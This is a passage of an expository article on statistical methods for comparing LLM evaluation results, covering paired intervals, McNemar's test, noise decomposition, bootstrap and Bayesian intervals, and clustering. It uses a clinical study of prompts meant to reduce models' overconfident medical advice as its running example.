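The unpaired formula gives a variance of 0.250 + 0.186 = 0.436 and a half-width of about 3.7 points. The correlation between the two sets of results is about 0.38. A researcher using unrelated questions would need about 1,920 per condition, instead of 1,200, to match the paired precision. Both half-widths treat the 1,200 pairs as independent, but the pairs are clustered because four models answered the same 300 items.

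### When pairing gains little

If the two conditions have equal variances, the paired variance is (1 − correlation) times the unpaired one. Miller illustrates this with scores whose correlation is 0.5, which should halve the variance, from 1/6 to 1/12. (The paper prints a reduction of one third, to 1/9, but its own inputs give 1/12.)

Afrasyab's data show how much the gain can vary. The published rates and p-values for each model determine its discordant-pair counts, which add up to the published totals of 348 and 52. The remaining columns are calculated from these counts, with half-widths in percentage points.

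| Model (300 pairs each) | Error only at baseline | Error only under intervention | Correlation | Half-width, unpaired | Half-width, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 77 | 19 | 0.37 | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 135 | 6 | 0.25 | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 104 | 14 | 0.26 | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 32 | 13 | 0.09 | 4.5 | 4.3 |

Pairing barely changes the standard error for Grok, because its errors at baseline do little to predict its errors under the intervention. Grok made 36 errors at baseline and 17 under the intervention, but only 4 questions had errors in both conditions, and about 2 would be expected by chance.

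All four correlations are below the pooled figure of 0.38. The two results in each pooled pair come from the same model as well as the same question, and Gemini often makes errors under both prompts while Grok rarely does under either. Such differences between models account for a little under half of the pooled covariance.

Pairing also gains nothing when an intervention removes every error, because the intervention results then don't vary and their covariance with the baseline results is zero. Occasionally the covariance is negative because the intervention causes errors mainly on questions that had no errors before. The paired interval is then wider than the unpaired one, but it is still the right one to report.

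### McNemar's test

McNemar's test asks whether a split as uneven as 348 to 52 could plausibly arise if the intervention made no difference. Each discordant pair would then be like a coin toss. In 400 tosses the expected number of heads is 200, with a standard deviation of 10, so 348 is 14.8 standard deviations too many. The usual test statistic is the square of that figure:

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{296^2}{400} \approx 219$$

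Afrasyab reports a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁹, the probability of a split at least this uneven if the intervention did nothing. When there are few discordant pairs, an exact version of the test adds up the coin-toss probabilities directly. This gave a p-value of one in eight for the six-to-one split among the 20 invented questions.

The test and the interval use nearly the same information. Wang shows that the test uses b + c as the variance of b − c, while the interval's standard error uses b + c − (b − c)²/N. These variances are almost equal when the reduction is small. The reduction in Afrasyab's data is large, so the estimate is 16.4 standard errors from zero by the interval's formula and 14.8 by the test's.

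A p-value can't replace the interval, because it doesn't give the size of the reduction. McNemar's test doesn't use the questions where both answers got the same label. If the same 348 and 52 discordant pairs had come from 12,000 questions instead of 1,200, the p-value would be identical, but the reduction would be about 2.5 percentage points instead of 24.7. A hospital might well adopt a prompt for the larger reduction and ignore the smaller one. A large p-value also doesn't show that an intervention failed. The 20-question test had a p-value of 0.125 but an estimated reduction of 25 points, so more questions are needed.

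The simplest solution is to report both a significance test and an interval for the paired difference. Hanna and Feng (2026) do this in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, which compares ways of putting multiple-choice questions to four models. They give exact McNemar tests of accuracy and 95% bootstrap intervals for the paired differences, so a reader can see whether a change is distinguishable from zero and how large it might be.

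### Data noise and prediction noise

The standard error combines two kinds of chance variation. Data noise comes from which questions happened to be in the test. Prediction noise comes from the model answering the same question differently each time. If u is the chance of an overconfident error on a particular question at baseline, and v is the chance under the intervention, Wang's decomposition becomes

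$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \underbrace{\text{Var}(u-v)}_{\text{data noise}} + \underbrace{\text{average of } \bigl[u(1-u) + v(1-v)\bigr]}_{\text{prediction noise}}$$

If the model is completely consistent, every u and v is either 0 or 1, so the second term is zero and all the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. If instead every question has a 50% chance of an error at baseline and a 25% chance under the intervention, the true reduction is 25 percentage points on each question. The choice of questions then makes no difference, and all the uncertainty is prediction noise. Pairing doesn't reduce the uncertainty in this case, because it can only remove variation that both answers to a question share.

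In Wang's measurements of paired differences, prediction noise is usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from prediction noise was about twice that from data noise for typical pairs of models. The ratio can be higher for closely related models. When Wang compared two training runs that started from the same version of a model, the prediction noise was about six times the data noise.

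A single pair of runs can't separate data noise from prediction noise. Separating them requires at least two answers per question under each condition. Even then, the variance of the question averages includes the prediction variance divided by the number of answers per question, and subtracting that term leaves the data variance. In Wang's test on MATH500 with five answers per question, omitting this correction made the estimate of data noise off by about 70%, and adding questions did not reduce the error.

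Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, to get rid of prediction noise, unless the aim is to study the model at the new setting. Suppose that a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The variance is then 1/12 from the questions (data noise) and 1/6 from the answers (prediction noise), or 1/4 in total. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The total variance is still 1/4, but it now comes entirely from the questions, and asking each question more times cannot reduce it. Wang found much the same on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code. Data noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise was larger at 0.8, with about the same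 total. A low temperature can also change the error rate, so the test may no longer describe the system people use.

### Averaging several answers

Asking each question K times and averaging the results divides the prediction variance by K and leaves the data variance alone. In Miller's example with difficulty spread evenly from 0 to 1, the variance of a single score shrinks to this fraction of its original size:

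$$\frac{1 + 2/K}{3}$$

Sampling two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance by a third, four by half, and six by five ninths. A third of the original variance comes from the questions, so it remains however large K, the number of answers per question, becomes.

Averaging several answers per question removes a larger share of the variance in a paired comparison, because pairing has already reduced the data noise. Suppose both conditions have the same even spread of difficulty and their question averages have a correlation of 0.5. With one answer per question, the data variance of the difference is 1/12 and its prediction variance is 1/3. Averaging K answers per question leaves (1 + 4/K)/5 of the total variance, so four answers remove 60% of it, and the reduction approaches 80% as K grows.

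Wang shows the combined effect on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them.

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6% | 11% |
| Unpaired, averaged | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, averaged | 1–2% | 2–4% |

(The first row of Wang's table gives 12% because it uses the rounded standard error; the text gives 11%.) Pairing and averaging each produce about the same improvement alone, and together they reduce the smallest detectable difference to between a third and a fifth of its original size.

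All of Wang's data concern correctness, and the paper leaves open whether the findings apply to other kinds of test. Overconfidence may behave differently, because a model could answer a question correctly every time but only sometimes add a warning, or it could always sound certain while its answers vary.

Afrasyab provides a little evidence on prediction noise. Two cheaper models answered 40 questions five times under each prompt, at a temperature of 0.8. The judge gave all five answers the same label in 68% of cases. The estimated reductions averaged 44 points for one model and 31 for the other, with spreads across the five runs of 6.5 and 4.5 points respectively. None of that spread is data noise, because the questions were the same each time. This outcome clearly has prediction noise, but five runs on 40 questions are too few to say how much.

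Afrasyab's main results also allow a check on a rule of thumb from Wang's paper, that the standard error of a paired difference is roughly that of a single score, √(p(1 − p)/N). With the baseline rate as p, the rule gives 1.44 points for the pooled data, close to the actual 1.51. For Gemini alone it gives 2.3 points, but the actual figure is 3.2. Wang derived the rule from pairs of models with similar scores, whereas the intervention changed Gemini's error rate by 30 points. Calculating an interval from the discordant pairs takes little more work and doesn't depend on the rule.

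The standard error has to be computed from the N question averages. Treating all K answers to each question as separate data points would make the interval too narrow, because they are not independent. Averaging can also make a trivial difference statistically significant. Wang imagines two models with accuracies of 60% and 61% on every question. Enough repetition would show that the second is better, but few users would notice the difference.

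Averages can also mislead about a system that combines several answers before replying. If one model is right 60% of the time on every question and another 90%, a majority vote over many answers from each model brings both close to 100%, so a developer who plans to deploy such a vote should test the vote itself.

Where good questions are plentiful, it is better to add questions than to repeat them. With a fixed budget of M answers per condition, the variance of the estimated reduction is

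$$\frac{K \times \text{data variance} + \text{prediction variance}}{M}$$

which is lowest when K is 1. Repetition makes sense when new questions are expensive, for example because doctors have to write them. A researcher who wants to measure prediction noise needs at least some of it anyway.

### How many questions to ask

A test can miss a real reduction by chance. Its power is the probability of detecting a reduction of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The smallest reduction that a test can detect with this power is 2.8 standard errors. Excluding zero takes 1.96 of these, and the other 0.84 allow for an estimate below the true value. The thresholds in the HumanEval table leave out this allowance, so a true difference equal to its threshold would reach significance only about half the time.

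If r is the expected share of discordant pairs, and the reduction is small enough to ignore its square, the smallest detectable reduction δ and the number of questions needed are

$$\delta \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{r}{N}} \qquad N \approx \frac{7.85\,r}{\delta^2}$$

The table gives δ in percentage points, assuming independent questions and one answer per condition.

| Questions | 10% discordant | 20% discordant | 30% discordant | 50% discordant |
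|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.9 | 12.5 | 15.3 | 19.8 |
| 300 | 5.1 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 11.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| 3,000 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.6 |

The first figure in the top row is only a rough guide. With 100 questions and 10% discordant pairs, only ten pairs are discordant, and the exact test would require a split of at least nine to one to show a significant difference.

A researcher needs about 630 questions to detect a five-point reduction when 20% of pairs are discordant. The discordant share is hard to know beforehand. A pilot run gives an estimate, but the share also depends on how well the intervention works, since every error it removes creates a discordant pair. Afrasyab reports a smallest detectable reduction of 4.2 points for the clinical test, which matches a calculation from the observed variance. That variance is relatively low because the formula subtracts the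 square of the 24.7-point reduction. With the same discordant share of one third but a true reduction of only about four points, the formula would subtract almost nothing, and the smallest detectable reduction would be 4.7 points. A weaker intervention would probably also produce fewer discordant pairs, which would lower that figure.

Miller's planning formula keeps the two kinds of noise separate, so it also shows what averaging would achieve:

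$$N = \frac{7.85}{\delta^2}\left(\text{data variance} + \frac{\text{prediction variance}}{K}\right)$$

Both variances here are those of the paired difference. With 198 questions, the even spread of difficulty and a correlation of 0.5, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to about 7. Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for new tests, citing an example in which detecting a three-point difference takes 969. That example uses the mistaken variance of 1/9. With 1/12, it takes about 730 questions, so the recommendation is cautious.

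### Questions chosen because the baseline failed

Pairing cancels whatever affects both answers to a question equally. It can't correct the bias introduced when researchers use the baseline results to choose the questions.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of an overconfident error on each of 100 questions. In the first run it makes about 50 errors. A researcher keeps those 50 questions as the hard cases and tries a new prompt that has no effect. The model makes about 25 errors on them, so the error rate seems to have fallen from 100% to 50%. The paired statistics also wrongly support an improvement. All 25 discordant pairs favour the new prompt, because every chosen question started with an error and none could gain one. The exact test gives a p-value of about one in 17 million, and the 95% interval for the reduction runs from 36 to 64 points.

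Statisticians call this regression to the mean. How strong it is depends on how consistent the model is. A question with error probability u enters the selected set with probability u and then produces a second error with probability u, so the expected error rate on the second attempt is

$$\frac{\text{average of } u^2}{\text{average of } u}$$

If the model fails each question either always or never, the expected share of errors that recur on a second run is 1, and there is no false reduction. If the probability of failure, u, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, that share is two thirds, so a third of the errors disappear without any intervention.

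The selection is often less obvious than in this example. A team might drop questions the baseline answered well because they seem too easy, or collect test questions from user complaints about the current system. Trying several baseline prompts once each and keeping the worst for the comparison has a similar effect.

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, shows how lopsided results become after sorting questions by an earlier score. He compared Llama-3-8B with the later Llama-3.1-8B on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, with ten answers per question from each version. In the lowest accuracy group, where the old version was right at most twice in ten attempts, 163 of the 454 questions he analysed reliably improved and none got worse. In the highest group, 105 of 187 got worse and none improved. Overall accuracy rose by only 1.6 points.

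Cacioli considers the pattern consistent with regression toward the mean, combined with real changes in particular subjects. Part of the pattern also arises because accuracy has little room to fall on a question with almost no correct answers. A study of only the lowest group would have reported a large improvement, and a study of only the highest group would have reported a large decline. The data concern accuracy, but sorting questions this way would also distort a count of overconfident errors.

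To correct this, the researcher can use the first run only to choose questions, then run the baseline again on those questions and compare the intervention with this second run. In the example, the second run and the intervention would each produce about 25 errors, for an estimated reduction of about zero. If an effective intervention reduced the number to 15, the original comparison would show a fall of 70 percentage points (from 50 errors to 15), whereas the new one would show the true fall of 20 points (from 25 errors to 15). The result would then apply to the kind of questions the baseline tends to fail, which may be what the researcher wants to know.

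Researchers can also choose difficult questions without looking at any model's answers. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, tested whether models report an impossible problem as solved, which is an overconfident error. (This is Jun Wang, not the Wang who measured the noise.) For their simpler set of mechanics problems, they picked the hardest tenth using a score that did not depend on the models' answers. They fixed each test set before running any model on it, so they could not select questions because a baseline model had failed them.

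Comparing two baseline runs on the full set of questions is a useful check even when nobody has selected the questions. The discordant share should be about twice the average of u(1 − u), since Wang shows that the variance between two runs of the same model is twice its prediction variance. If difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, that is one third, the same as in Afrasyab's study. But the discordant questions should split almost evenly between the two runs, rather than 348 to 52. A clearly uneven split would mean that something changed between the runs, such as the model or how the judge labelled the answers.

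A second attempt is a fair control only if it is made under the same conditions as the first. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) studies whether hints help small language models correct their mistakes. Its control replaced the hint with a short message saying that the previous answer was wrong and asking for the answer again. The gains were small and inconsistent, which suggests that the hints' effect did not come from the extra attempt alone. But the message is itself an intervention, and on a question with two possible answers it practically gives away the correct one. A true rerun would ask the model the original question in a new conversation, without mentioning the first attempt.

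Gaps that get attention because they are large are more likely than most to have been enlarged by chance. In two of Yang and Wang's comparisons, a newer version of a model rejected more of the impossible problems than an older one, but only one of the two gaps reappeared when they ran the models again. With 30 impossible problems in the set, the other gap may have been due to chance.

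## The case for bootstrap, exact and Bayesian intervals

The standard-error interval works when the measure is an average and the questions are numerous and unrelated. Studies of overconfidence often break at least one of these conditions. Calibration error isn't an average, a specialist test may have only a few dozen questions, and researchers often collect several answers to the same question. Bootstrap, exact and Bayesian methods each deal with some of these problems, and they sometimes give different intervals for the same data.

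### Drawing whole questions

The bootstrap replaces the formula with a simulation. It treats the observed questions as a stand-in for the population and draws new tests from them. For a paired comparison with N questions, the procedure is:

1. Draw N question identifiers at random with replacement, so that some questions appear several times and others not at all.
2. For each identifier drawn, copy both of its results, baseline and intervention.
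3. Compute the reduction on this resample.
4. Repeat the first three steps, usually thousands of times.
5. Sort the reductions and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the 95% interval.

For the 20 invented questions with a 25-point reduction, the bootstrap gives an interval of about 0 to 50 points, compared with 1 to 49 from the standard error. O'Connor (2018) recommends 10,000 to 100,000 resamples in the lecture slides *Statistical Testing in NLP (II)*. Using that many makes the simulation error negligible, but it can't make up for having only 20 questions.

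Step 2 keeps the pairs together. If a researcher instead draws one set of questions for the baseline and another for the intervention, a hard question can appear three times in one condition and be missing from the other. This simulates an experiment with two unrelated sets of questions, and the interval for the 20 questions widens to about −5 to 55 points. The point estimate is the same either way, so the mistake is easy to miss.

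The percentile method assumes that the resampled estimates are centred on the original one. The bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap, or BCa, corrects for any shift using the share of resampled estimates that fall below the original. If the share is 40% instead of half, the interval runs from roughly the 0.7th to the 92.7th percentile, which moves it down. A second adjustment allows for a standard error that changes with the true value. BCa estimates the size of this adjustment by recalculating the result with each question left out in turn.

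Every version of the bootstrap draws only from the questions that were asked. O'Connor's slides reproduce a 2012 experiment by Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues on programs that analyse sentence structure. They treated a collection of 24,000 sentences as the whole population and repeatedly drew test sets of 1,600 from it. When the bootstrap p-value was close to 0.05, the program that did better on the test set was also better on the whole collection 92% of the time. When they instead tested the programs on newspaper text and the p-value was close to 0.05, the program that did better was also better on the more varied collection only 48% of the time.

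### Calibration error and AUROC

Miller accepts the bootstrap for complicated estimators, and AUROC is one. The ten answers in the earlier example form 24 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, but each answer appears in four or six pairs, so the 24 comparisons are not independent. The bootstrap avoids this problem by resampling the questions and recomputing the AUROC for each sample.

Calibration error needs similar treatment, because an answer's contribution depends on the others in its bin. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, used the bootstrap for this measure and a different test for the Brier score. They showed six open models a question with a proposed answer and asked how confident each was that the answer was correct. The same wording appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written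 it, or in the user's turn, so only the answer's apparent author changed.

Confidence was higher when the answer seemed to be the model's own. The increase averaged 16 percentage points when the researchers measured confidence by the probability of the word "true", 18 when they asked for a percentage and 27 when they asked for a phrase such as "somewhat high". Calibration error was also higher in all 18 combinations of model and method, but the difference was significant in only 15 under the bootstrap. All 18 differences were significant for the Brier score, which has a value for each answer and which they tested with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test ranks the paired differences by size and compares the ranks of the positive differences with those of the negative ones.

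One of the three exceptions shows how calibration error can hide a change. For Qwen3-4B, the average probability of "true" rose by 16 points, but the calibration error rose by only 0.002. Calibration error ignores the direction of each gap, so a model that goes from too little confidence to too much can end up with the same score. The paper used 1,000 resamples and a significance level of 1%. This leaves only five resamples in each tail, so borderline results could change in a rerun.

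Two measures can also move in opposite directions. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, asked seven models that read images and text to judge whether an input was unsafe. For each model on each of two benchmarks, they compared the probability from one selected prompt with the average probability from 15 wordings, giving 14 comparisons. They resampled the inputs 10,000 times and recomputed log loss and calibration error each time. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label. A probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69 to that average and a probability of 0.01 contributes 4.6, so a few confident errors can dominate it.

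Averaging the wordings lowered log loss in all 14 comparisons, and 13 of the intervals excluded zero. Calibration error fell in 12 comparisons and rose in 2, and all 14 of those intervals excluded zero. With MiniCPM-V-4.5 on the benchmark UnsafeBench, log loss improved from 0.641 to 0.608 while calibration error worsened from 0.090 to 0.119, probably because averaging removes extreme probabilities, which log loss penalizes most, but can also pull well-calibrated ones towards the middle. The evidence for the two increases in calibration error is fairly weak, since their p-values are 0.017 and 0.040 and a strict correction for 14 comparisons would require one below about 0.004. The intervals also treat the selected prompt as fixed, so they leave out the uncertainty from choosing it.

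Log loss is an average, so Miller's formula would have worked for it. The bootstrap has a problem with calibration error because the usual binned estimate is biased, and *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) shows that the bias is large for perfectly calibrated models. Suppose a bin holds 25 answers with a confidence of 0.6, and the model is right 60% of the time in the long run. The share of correct answers among the 25 will typically be about 0.08 above or below 0.6. The estimate counts every difference as positive, so differences in separate bins add up instead of cancelling.

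Resampling adds a second round of the same noise. In this example, the average gap in the resamples would be about 0.11, although the true gap is zero. The bias doesn't cancel in a paired comparison, because it is largest where calibration is best. If the baseline states 0.8 confidence for answers that are right 60% of the time, and the intervention lowers the stated confidence to 0.6, the true reduction in the gap is 0.20. With 25 answers per bin, the measured reduction would average about 0.12 in the original sample and about 0.10 in the resamples. A percentile interval would therefore tend to understate the improvement.

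More answers per bin reduce this bias. The 2020 paper also tests two corrected estimators, one that subtracts an estimate of the bias and one that chooses the number of bins from the data. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) constructs an interval for a squared version of the measure and includes zero whenever the estimate is small enough to be consistent with perfect calibration. A percentile bootstrap of the binned error would almost never include zero, because nearly every resample has some gap between confidence and accuracy. But the 2024 interval applies to one set of answers, and a comparison needs an interval for the difference in error between two sets.

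### Tests with few questions

Bowyer and colleagues object to the normal approximation even for simple averages. They simulated 80,000 tests with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, each with a known true accuracy, and counted how often each method's interval contained that accuracy. With 100 questions, the standard 95% interval did so 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap interval also covered the true accuracy less than 95% of the time, even with 10,000 resamples.

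Their simulation draws the true rate evenly from 0 to 1, and the approximation is much worse near the ends of that range. For 100 questions, the binomial formula gives coverage of about 94% if the true rate is 50%, but only about 87% if it is 2%. At 2%, about 13% of tests would contain no errors, and the standard interval would then shrink to a single point at zero. Overconfident errors can be this rare in a good system, so the objection matters more for these errors than it would seem from the 92.5% figure.

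For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson score interval, which tests each candidate rate using the standard error that rate would imply. For paired comparisons, they recommend a Bayesian model whose unknowns are the two success rates and a correlation between the results. The method draws 10,000 combinations of these from a prior distribution, weights each by how well it predicts the observed pairs, and computes the interval from the weighted draws. In their paired simulations, all the non-Bayesian methods had coverage well below the target on small tests.

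The Bayesian method had an advantage here, since the simulated true values came from the same distribution as its prior. When the two match, a 95% credible interval must contain the true value 95% of the time on average. Bowyer and colleagues also tried priors that didn't match, and found that Bayesian coverage generally stayed at least as good as that of the normal approximation. This result is weaker than the main figures suggest, but it still favours the Bayesian method for small tests. They also found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow for the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that are right with the share of right items that are flagged. This counts against treating the bootstrap as the natural choice for complicated measures.

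Non-Bayesian alternatives exist for paired rates too. In 1998, Robert Newcombe published an interval that combines two Wilson intervals with the correlation between the conditions, and Toshiro Tango published a score interval that needs only the number of questions and the discordant counts b and c. Tango's interval contains every possible reduction δ for which

$$\left|\frac{b-c-N\delta}{\sqrt{N\,(2q+\delta-\delta^2)}}\right| \le 1.96$$

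where q is the most likely rate of new errors if the true reduction were δ. At δ = 0, the squared ratio is McNemar's test statistic. For the 20 invented questions, Tango's interval is about −1 to 49 points, which includes zero, unlike the standard one. The difference is clearest when 100 questions produce no discordant pairs at all. The standard and bootstrap intervals are then both exactly zero wide, while Tango's runs from −3.7 to 3.7 points.

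### Five errors removed and none added

Suppose a model makes 20 overconfident errors on 100 questions at baseline. The intervention removes 5 of them and adds none, so the estimated reduction is 5 percentage points. The results below are new calculations for this example.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard error of the paired differences | 0.7 to 9.3 points |
| Paired bootstrap, percentiles | 1 to 10 points |
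| Tango's score interval | 1.1 to 11.2 points |
| Bayesian interval, one added to each cell of the table | about 0.5 to 10 points |
| Bootstrap with the conditions resampled separately | about −5 to 15 points |
| Exact McNemar test | p = 0.0625 |

The separate bootstrap is a mistake, but the other methods are all common. Four intervals exclude zero, but the exact test isn't significant at the usual 0.05 level.

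The exact p-value is the chance that five coin tosses all land the same way, 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. This is the smallest p-value that five discordant pairs can give, so the test could not have reached 0.05. Six pairs in the same direction would give 0.031.

The bootstrap excludes zero for a different reason. A resample shows no reduction only if it misses all five changed questions, which happens with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. Another 3.1% of resamples draw a changed question exactly once, so the 2.5th percentile is a reduction of one question, or 1 percentage point. No resample can show an increase in errors, because the data contain no new errors. The bootstrap in effect assumes that the intervention never causes them, although finding none in 100 questions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

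The percentile interval can sometimes exclude zero on too little evidence. It would also exclude zero if the intervention had removed only four errors and added none, even though four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight. The exact test, however, is very conservative. Suppose the intervention has no effect and 5% of questions change label by chance, equally often in each direction. Across many tests of 100 questions, the exact test would give a false positive about 1% of the time, while the percentile interval would wrongly exclude zero just under 5% of the time, close to its stated rate.

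The methods therefore differ in what they hold fixed. The exact test fixes the number of discordant pairs at five and lets only their split vary. The bootstrap and Tango's interval also let the number vary, and many repetitions of the test would have too few discordant pairs to show a difference. The mid-p version of the exact test, a common compromise, counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives a p-value of 0.031.

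The choice of bootstrap affects whether the interval here excludes zero. O'Connor's slides give a version with firmer theoretical support, which reflects the percentiles around the estimate. This changes the interval from 1–10 to 0–9.

The Bayesian calculation, which starts from a count of one in every cell, gives a probability of 1 in 64 that the intervention increases errors. If the added count goes only to new errors and not to removed ones, the probability becomes 1 in 32, which equals the one-sided p-value. Bowyer and colleagues describe a similar link, which Altham found in 1969, between Fisher's exact test for unpaired data and a very pessimistic prior. When one imaginary question in the prior can change the probability by a factor of two, there are too few data to settle whether the intervention reduces errors. A researcher should report both counts, five errors removed and no new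 ones, and run more questions.

### What belongs in one draw

All of these intervals assume that the questions are independent. If a test includes three paraphrases of a question, five answers to it, or answers from four models, those results form a cluster, and the bootstrap should resample the whole cluster. Resampling single rows would treat a question that was hard for every model as several separate pieces of evidence. In the study of apparent authorship, each question produced four confidence figures, one for each answer option, which also form a cluster.

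Miller gives a formula that does the same for the standard error. If D is the paired difference for one result and D̄ the average over all N results, then

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{clusters}}\Bigl(\sum_{\text{results in cluster}}(D-\bar D)\Bigr)^2}$$

The formula adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring the sum. Deviations with the same sign therefore make the squares larger and widen the interval, while deviations with opposite signs cancel and narrow it.

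The 20 invented questions show both effects. Suppose they are ten cases, each in two wordings. The intervention removed six errors and added one, which gives a standard error of 12 points without clustering. If the six removed errors are both wordings of three cases, the clustered standard error is about 16 points. If they come from six different cases, and the added error is on the other wording of one of those cases, it is about 8 points. The two-by-two table is the same either way, so a reader can't work out the right interval from the published counts alone.

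Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models on three real benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What forms a cluster | Clustered SE | Unclustered SE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | questions about one passage | 1.34 | 0.44 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | questions about one passage | 0.51 | 0.46 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | one question in several languages | 1.62 | 0.86 | 1.88 |

The ratio for DROP means that its 9,622 questions are about as informative as 1,030 independent ones. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), a paper on planning the precision of evaluations, raises the same concern. Miller's ratios are for single scores, though, and the ratio for a paired reduction may be smaller.

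Afrasyab's clinical study tested four models on each of 300 items, so each item is a cluster of four results. His protocol called for resampling by item, but his methods section describes resampling paired differences, and the published interval matches the unclustered calculation. With four results per item, clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + 3ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the paired differences of two models on the same item. This table applies that formula to his published counts.

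| Correlation ρ | Half-width in points | Equivalent independent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| −0.14 | 2.2 | about 2,070 |
| 0 | 3.0 | 1,200 |
| 0.2 | 3.7 | 750 |
| 0.5 | 4.7 | 480 |
| 1 | 5.9 | 300 |

Even if all four models always changed together, the interval for the 24.7-point reduction would run from about 19 to 31 points, so clustering can't account for the reduction. Afrasyab also fitted a regression that allows for correlation within items, which also showed a clear reduction.

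The design makes a slight negative correlation likely. Every item has one result from each model, so resampling items keeps the mix of models fixed. Resampling individual pairs can change the mix, and a draw with more results from Claude Opus 4.8 (a 43-point reduction) and fewer from Grok 4.3 (6 points) would show a larger average reduction. Removing this source of variation would narrow the interval's half-width by about 3%.

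The study's item-clustered interval is narrower than it would be if the pairs were independent. On a subset of 120 items and 480 pairs, the reduction was 23.8 points with an interval of 20.2 to 27.3, a half-width of about 3.6. Independent pairs would give a half-width of at least 3.8, even with no new errors, and about 4.6 if new errors were as common as in the full study. Explaining the gap would take a correlation of about −0.14 between pairs on the same item, meaning that the models tended to improve on different items. This is possible, but confirming it would require the results for each item.

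Some of the 300 items are reworded or shortened versions of source cases. If the set includes two versions of the same case, the cluster should be the case rather than the item.

When the data have several levels, researchers can use a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws source cases with replacement, then draws wordings or answers with replacement within each case. The second stage is only appropriate for items that represent a larger population. If the claim concerns four named models, every bootstrap sample should include all four.

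The second stage can also count the same noise twice. If a model answers each question five times, the question averages already contain a fifth of the prediction variance. Redrawing the five answers adds another 80% of that amount, which makes the interval too wide. Resampling only the questions and keeping each one's five answers together avoids this. *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026), a post on Indeed's engineering blog, compares several ways to resample repeated runs and finds that two are overly conservative and another estimates a different quantity.

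Replacing repeated answers with their most common label, an option Indeed lists, measures a voting system instead of a single answer. If each attempt has a 30% chance of an overconfident error, the majority label of five attempts is an error only 16% of the time.

None of this helps much when there are few clusters. A test with 200 questions about eight patients has only eight independent draws, and a bootstrap of eight patients has the same weakness as a bootstrap of eight questions. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated clustered tests, and on small ones neither the ordinary standard error nor the clustered one gave the right coverage. Only a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own success rate and estimates how much those rates vary did so. But its prior again matched the simulation, and with eight patients the prior would strongly affect the result.

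## A clinical study that measured unsafe overconfidence in four models

In July 2026 Afrasyab, a physician who founded a healthcare consultancy, released a preprint on whether a prompt can stop language models from giving firm clinical advice on too little information. Four models answered the same questions under a standard prompt and under an evidence-sufficiency prompt, which asks for an answer in labelled sections and tells the model to give a firm conclusion only if the evidence supports one. An automated judge flagged half as many answers for unsafe overconfidence under the second prompt. Another judge found a much smaller reduction, and doctors who reviewed samples of the answers considered few unsafe.

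### Clinical questions with information removed

Each model answered 300 items from three public sources. Half came from Real-POCQi, a set of 620 questions that US physicians asked the clinical AI tool OpenEvidence during one week of June 2026. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) released the set in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, after a language model had lightly reworded the questions to protect privacy. Afrasyab removed the clinical context from 143 of these 150 questions.

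Another 96 items come from MedR-Bench, which Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built from published case reports and described in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*. Its 957 diagnostic cases, about half of which involve rare diseases, list laboratory and imaging results separately from the patient's history, so a researcher can withhold only the results. Afrasyab withheld them in 44 cases and left 41 complete.

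The remaining 54 items come from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, most of these conversations are synthetic, and two of the test's themes are asking for missing context and responding under uncertainty. Afrasyab chose 51 items for those qualities, so he did not need to remove anything. The other 21 items, spread across all three sources, are harmless rewordings that test whether phrasing alone changes the answers.

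Withholding test results probably makes a diagnosis harder to support. Qiu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, the best model in their test, diagnosed 89.8% of cases correctly when it had every result and 71.8% when it had one round to request tests. This suggests that a case is often still solvable with some results missing.

It is less clear that removing context from the Real-POCQi questions left them unanswerable. Feng and colleagues drew half of their question pool from queries without any patient information, and most of the 20 sample questions they print ask for general knowledge. One asks what size distinguishes a nodule in the lung from a mass. That question has no patient context to remove, and the right response is a firm answer. The 143 Real-POCQi questions in Afrasyab's test may include more with patient details than the sample suggests. Since the 143 make up nearly half of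 the test, knowing how many had patient details would help a great deal in interpreting the result.

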